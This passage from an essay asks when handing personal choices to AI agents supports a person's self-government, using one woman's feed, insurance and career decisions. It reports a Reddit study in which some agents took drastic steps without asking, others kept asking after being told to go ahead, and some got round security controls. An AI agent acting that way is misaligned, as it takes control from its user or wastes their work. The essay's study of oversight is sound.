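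Among other remedies, Buijsman and colleagues suggest that designers could build in what they call "defeaters", information that gives the user a reason to doubt a recommendation. For example, the comparison site could warn Ruth that it has seen very few customers who take one of her drugs. The researchers expect less from the explanations AI systems currently offer, because studies have found that these do not help people catch more errors.

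Another remedy is to give the person a separate task instead of having them correct the machine. In one study of breast-cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system read the same scans independently, and a patient went for further tests if either flagged a problem. This took less work than using two radiologists and found more cancers. The radiologist also stayed in practice by reading the scans herself. When people have to share a task with AI, they can practise without it at intervals, as pilots do with autopilot. Designers can also add "positive friction", small interruptions that prompt people to think about what they value.

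Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet shown how well the warnings or the friction work. Most of their examples also concern professionals, whose employers can arrange second readings and training. Ruth would have to arrange these herself.

### Questions instead of steering

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) argues that an AI adviser's main purpose should be to prompt people to think. He sees a dilemma in which people who refuse AI's help may lose agency, because modern life involves more decisions than they can handle, while people who let AI frame their choices may lose autonomy and end up with what he calls "autocomplete for life". He thinks Sunstein's personalised nudges would lead to the second outcome. He also thinks the nudges would be hard to hold to account, because people who each see a different nudge have no shared experience to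 complain about.

His alternative is an AI system that asks questions, as Socrates did. A good question can lead people to change their minds by their own standards, whoever asks it. If the careers adviser asks Ruth how she would feel about working every other Christmas, and she realises that she would hate it, she has reached that conclusion herself, even though the adviser raised the question.

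Koralus calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if it would survive the questions worth asking about it. He imagines ordering dinner from a delivery app in a hurry. Left alone, he would choose fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, as he would after long reflection. A banner showing what is most popular today might make him worry about missing out and order something else. The banner is accurate and removes no options, but it leads him to a choice he would not endorse on reflection. This test suits people who have no settled preference, because a choice can pass it without matching a preference they already had.

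Koralus accepts that questions can manipulate people too, so he wants the system to behave like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main questions but does not push them towards the tutor's own answers. The tutor's views still influence which questions come up. Koralus hopes that communities of inquirers will develop the sets of questions, and that people will own their agents, keep their deliberations private and be able to choose among competing products. These are requirements for a future system, and he has not tested one.

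The main drawback is effort. Koralus concedes that unlimited questioning leads to paralysis, so he wants the system to keep the burden small. He also suggests that people arrange their surroundings so that the easy choice is usually one they would endorse. Someone who stocks the fridge with care, rather than with cake and champagne, can eat what is in it without much thought. Ruth's Sunday filter works the same way, because thinking once about what belongs in her feed spares her from thinking about every clip.

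A trial reported in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) suggests another harm. An AI agent helped people reflect, following a script that told it to get a decision at each step. When people hesitated, it asked again. Those who faced more of these demands reported more doubt afterwards, while people who answered the same questions in a journal showed no such harm. People who were already unsure probably hesitated more, which could explain part of the link. Still, the researchers sensibly recommend limiting how often an agent demands a decision. They also advise against praising an option while asking someone to choose, since the praise nudges the person towards it.

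*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) discusses research in which people responded to prompts to think for themselves only when they felt capable of it, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. Such prompts may help novices but seem tedious to experts. A system could adapt to each person, but it would then be assessing users' competence, which takes away some of their control over their own development. Ruth would find questions about bookkeeping tiresome. Questions about nursing could help her more, but she might feel least able to answer those and most tempted to ask for a verdict.

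Researchers have begun to build such agents for major personal decisions. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes one that avoids telling people what to do and bases its questions on how they have been thinking. *Why This and Not That?* (2026) describes a study of 62 people in the middle of a big life decision. In both studies, people wrote down their thoughts alone before talking to the agent. This order would give Ruth a record of what she thought before the adviser's questions could influence her.

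### Danaher's rules of thumb

The first of Danaher's three rules for deciding whether to use an assistant concerns skill. Besides asking whether a task is valuable in itself, people should consider how likely they are to lose access to the assistant, how large a part the task plays in their lives, and whether others rely on them for it. Danaher can forget how to track his spending because nobody pays him to do it, but Ruth would risk her livelihood if she forgot how to check accounts.

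His second rule, on autonomy, is that people should weigh the number of options they face against any objections to the assistant's maker, as carefully as they weigh other influences on their choices.

The third rule is about relationships and follows from Selinger's point about affectionate messages. It does not cover a text saying someone has arrived safely, which a phone could send automatically. When an act matters both for its effect and for the attention behind it, Danaher suggests doing it personally at least some of the time.

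These rules are easy to apply to vacuuming and restaurant bills, but harder when the user can't find out how an assistant makes money. They also give little guidance to someone who does not yet know what they want.

### Where people draw the line

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person judged one from each area. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), the average answer was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, 1.96 for professional tasks, 1.95 for physical health and 1.51 for mental health.

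Excluding mental health, the areas differed by less than half a point, and people often disagreed about the same area. In personal finance, about 19% wanted no automation and 17% wanted complete automation, so an insurance site that automatically enrolled everyone would probably please some customers and alarm others.

Trust in the AI agent had the strongest link with willingness to delegate. People wanted about 0.47 points more automation for each extra point of trust on a five-point scale. Those who feared that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. Other things being equal, someone extremely worried about this would want about 0.3 points less automation than someone not worried at all.

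After accounting for the area of life and other factors, Wheeler and colleagues found that people were no less willing to delegate tasks they thought affected their long-term well-being or identity. Mill might have expected people to keep such choices for themselves, and some of that reluctance may already show up in the differences between areas, such as the low figure for mental health.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted some automation how the AI should do the task. About two-thirds of the usable replies asked for help or collaboration, and nearly half asked the AI to do the task itself. The researchers describe a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work but the person keeps control of important decisions. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before booking. But only 8.8% of replies explicitly reserved a right to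 review, approve or override the AI's actions.

Many more people want such control when asked directly. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports early findings from more than a thousand people worldwide. For high-stakes matters such as money and medical decisions, about eight in ten preferred systems that ask permission, even if slower. Among people who used AI every day at work, 94% wanted a human to step in when it made an error. The organisation, which works to give the public a say in AI development, concludes that people may accept agents under "recoverable conditions", where they can correct mistakes and get help.

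Both surveys measured what people said they would accept, mostly from agents they had not used. More than half of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents used language models daily, so other Americans may be more cautious. Acceptance also does not show that delegation is good for someone's autonomy, since people may gladly hand over a choice they would have learned from making.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 in which an agent had departed from what its user expected. They sorted the problems into 23 kinds. Some agents took drastic steps without asking, while others kept asking after the user had told them to go ahead. One user complained of supervising an agent so closely that the job took several times longer than doing it alone.

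The researchers then showed examples to 73 experienced users. The kinds of failure these users considered most serious tended to be the ones they thought hardest to notice. They rated needless questions at 1.9 out of 5 for severity, compared with 4.2 for getting round security controls. If they are right, people could easily become annoyed by an agent's questions, turn the questions off and then miss a much worse failure.

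People also struggled to remember what had gone wrong. Before seeing examples, only about half described a specific failure, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds. After reading the examples, at least one person recognised each kind from experience. The Reddit posts leaned towards programming, so the mix of failures may differ for shopping or careers. But anyone who reviews an agent from memory will probably overlook many of its failures. Mittal and colleagues recommend that agents preview their plans, show during the task how each action relates to the user's goals, and provide evidence such as screenshots afterwards.

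### Six conditions

The arguments and evidence suggest six conditions that make delegation more likely to support self-government:

1. The person has a clear reflective preference. This answers the objection that there may be nothing settled for the system to serve.
2. The agent is loyal, and someone can enforce its loyalty. This answers the objection that it serves whoever built it.
3. The person can see the agent's errors. This answers McCord's worry that people who defer will not notice when advice is bad for them.
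4. The person can easily reverse the choice and leave the system. This gives substance to Sunstein's freedom to opt out, and reduces the power that republicans fear.
5. The person reviews the arrangement from time to time. This guards against preference drift, and against a system that faithfully serves an outdated preference.
6. There is little value in making the choice oneself. This answers Mill's objection that people develop their judgement by choosing.

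Delegation does not always have to meet all six conditions. If a map app sends Ruth down a slightly slower street, she loses almost nothing, even if she never finds out. The conditions matter more as the stakes rise, and some depend on others. For example, a right to leave and a yearly review are of little use to someone who can't see that anything is wrong.

When a condition fails, a person may still be able to delegate part of the choice. For example, someone without a clear preference can still let a system gather facts and remove options that are worse in every respect. Nobody has tested whether following a list like this makes people more self-governing, and the evidence for its items varies widely in strength. The case for visible errors draws on experiments and users' reports, while the case for keeping valuable choices rests largely on Mill's argument.

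### The feed, the insurance plan and the career move

Ruth's three choices meet the conditions to different degrees.

| Condition | Video feed | Insurance plan | Career move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reflective preference | Yes, about when to stop | Mostly | Not yet |
| Loyal agent | Doubtful if it maximises watch time | Depends on commissions | Depends on who pays |
| Visible errors | Some, such as lost sleep | Some, in the bills | Few until she has started |
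| Easy reversal | Yes, though habits persist | Once a year | Difficult after she resigns |
| Periodic review | Easy | Easy | Possible, but it may come too late |
| Little value in choosing herself | Yes, for single clips | Yes, for the sums | No |

Insurance is the best candidate for delegation. Ruth can give the site a clear rule, such as the cheapest plan that covers her doctor and both prescriptions, and decide for herself whether a wider choice of hospitals is worth $40 a month. She should also find out how the site makes money. The same arrangement would be riskier for her colleague with kidney disease, because one overlooked drug or specialist could cause serious harm before the next enrolment period.

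The feed easily meets the last condition, since Ruth would learn very little from picking each clip herself. It falls short on loyalty if the app is built to maximise watch time, because that differs from her aim, however well the app predicts what she will watch. She would do better to delegate to a tool designed to follow her written requests, such as Compass, and use a lock to enforce her bedtime. After a month, she could compare her sleep and viewing history with what she wrote on the first Sunday. If she judged only by how much she now enjoyed the feed, she might approve of a taste that the feed had given her.

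The career move fails most of the conditions, so Ruth should not delegate the decision, but she can still delegate a lot of the work. An adviser could find courses, add up the fees, report how many people her age finish them, and ask her questions once she has written down her own view. She should be able to say "I don't know yet" without the adviser asking again.

She can also make the choice meet the conditions better. Working weekend shifts as a care assistant would let her notice some mistakes sooner, and taking unpaid leave would make the move easier to reverse. She would then have more reason to try the adviser's suggestion, because following it would commit her to less.

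### Where the conditions conflict

Reviewing an algorithm's choices takes up attention that delegation is supposed to save. In the earlier example, Ruth spends five hours choosing insurance alone and forty minutes checking the site's pick. If she also compared all sixty plans every year to check the site's choice, she would spend five hours and forty minutes, longer than if she had never used it. If the comparison never changed her decision, she would still be $130 a year better off on the original figures, because the site makes fewer costly mistakes, but she would have no more time to think about nursing.

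A full comparison every third year would take an average of an hour and forty minutes a year, so she would still save two hours and forty minutes. She could save more by copying the breast-screening study, entering her details on a second site with different owners and looking closely only when the two sites disagreed. This would not help if the same insurers paid both sites, and it would disclose her prescriptions to another company.

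The personal details that help a system serve Ruth also help a disloyal owner exploit her. Koralus therefore wants people's agents to be private enough to protect freedom of thought. Until such agents exist, Ruth can give each system only the information its task requires. She has to list her prescriptions on the insurance site, but she doesn't have to mention that she is unhappy at work.

Permission requests create a similar problem. An agent that asks about everything wastes Ruth's time and may lead her to approve requests without reading them, but if it never asks, she may discover a serious mistake too late. She could let it act alone when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo, and require it to ask before it spends more than a set amount or gives up something she can't get back. Schrage's charter divides decisions similarly, although somebody still has to predict which mistakes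 will be minor.

Easy reversal can also defeat the purpose of delegating. A lock on the video app does not protect Ruth's Sunday decision if she can open it with a tap. She could let any change to the lock take effect the next morning, much as Phone Dashboard did with its limits. She would occasionally be locked out on an evening when she had a good reason to stay up, but she could still abandon the whole arrangement after a night's sleep.
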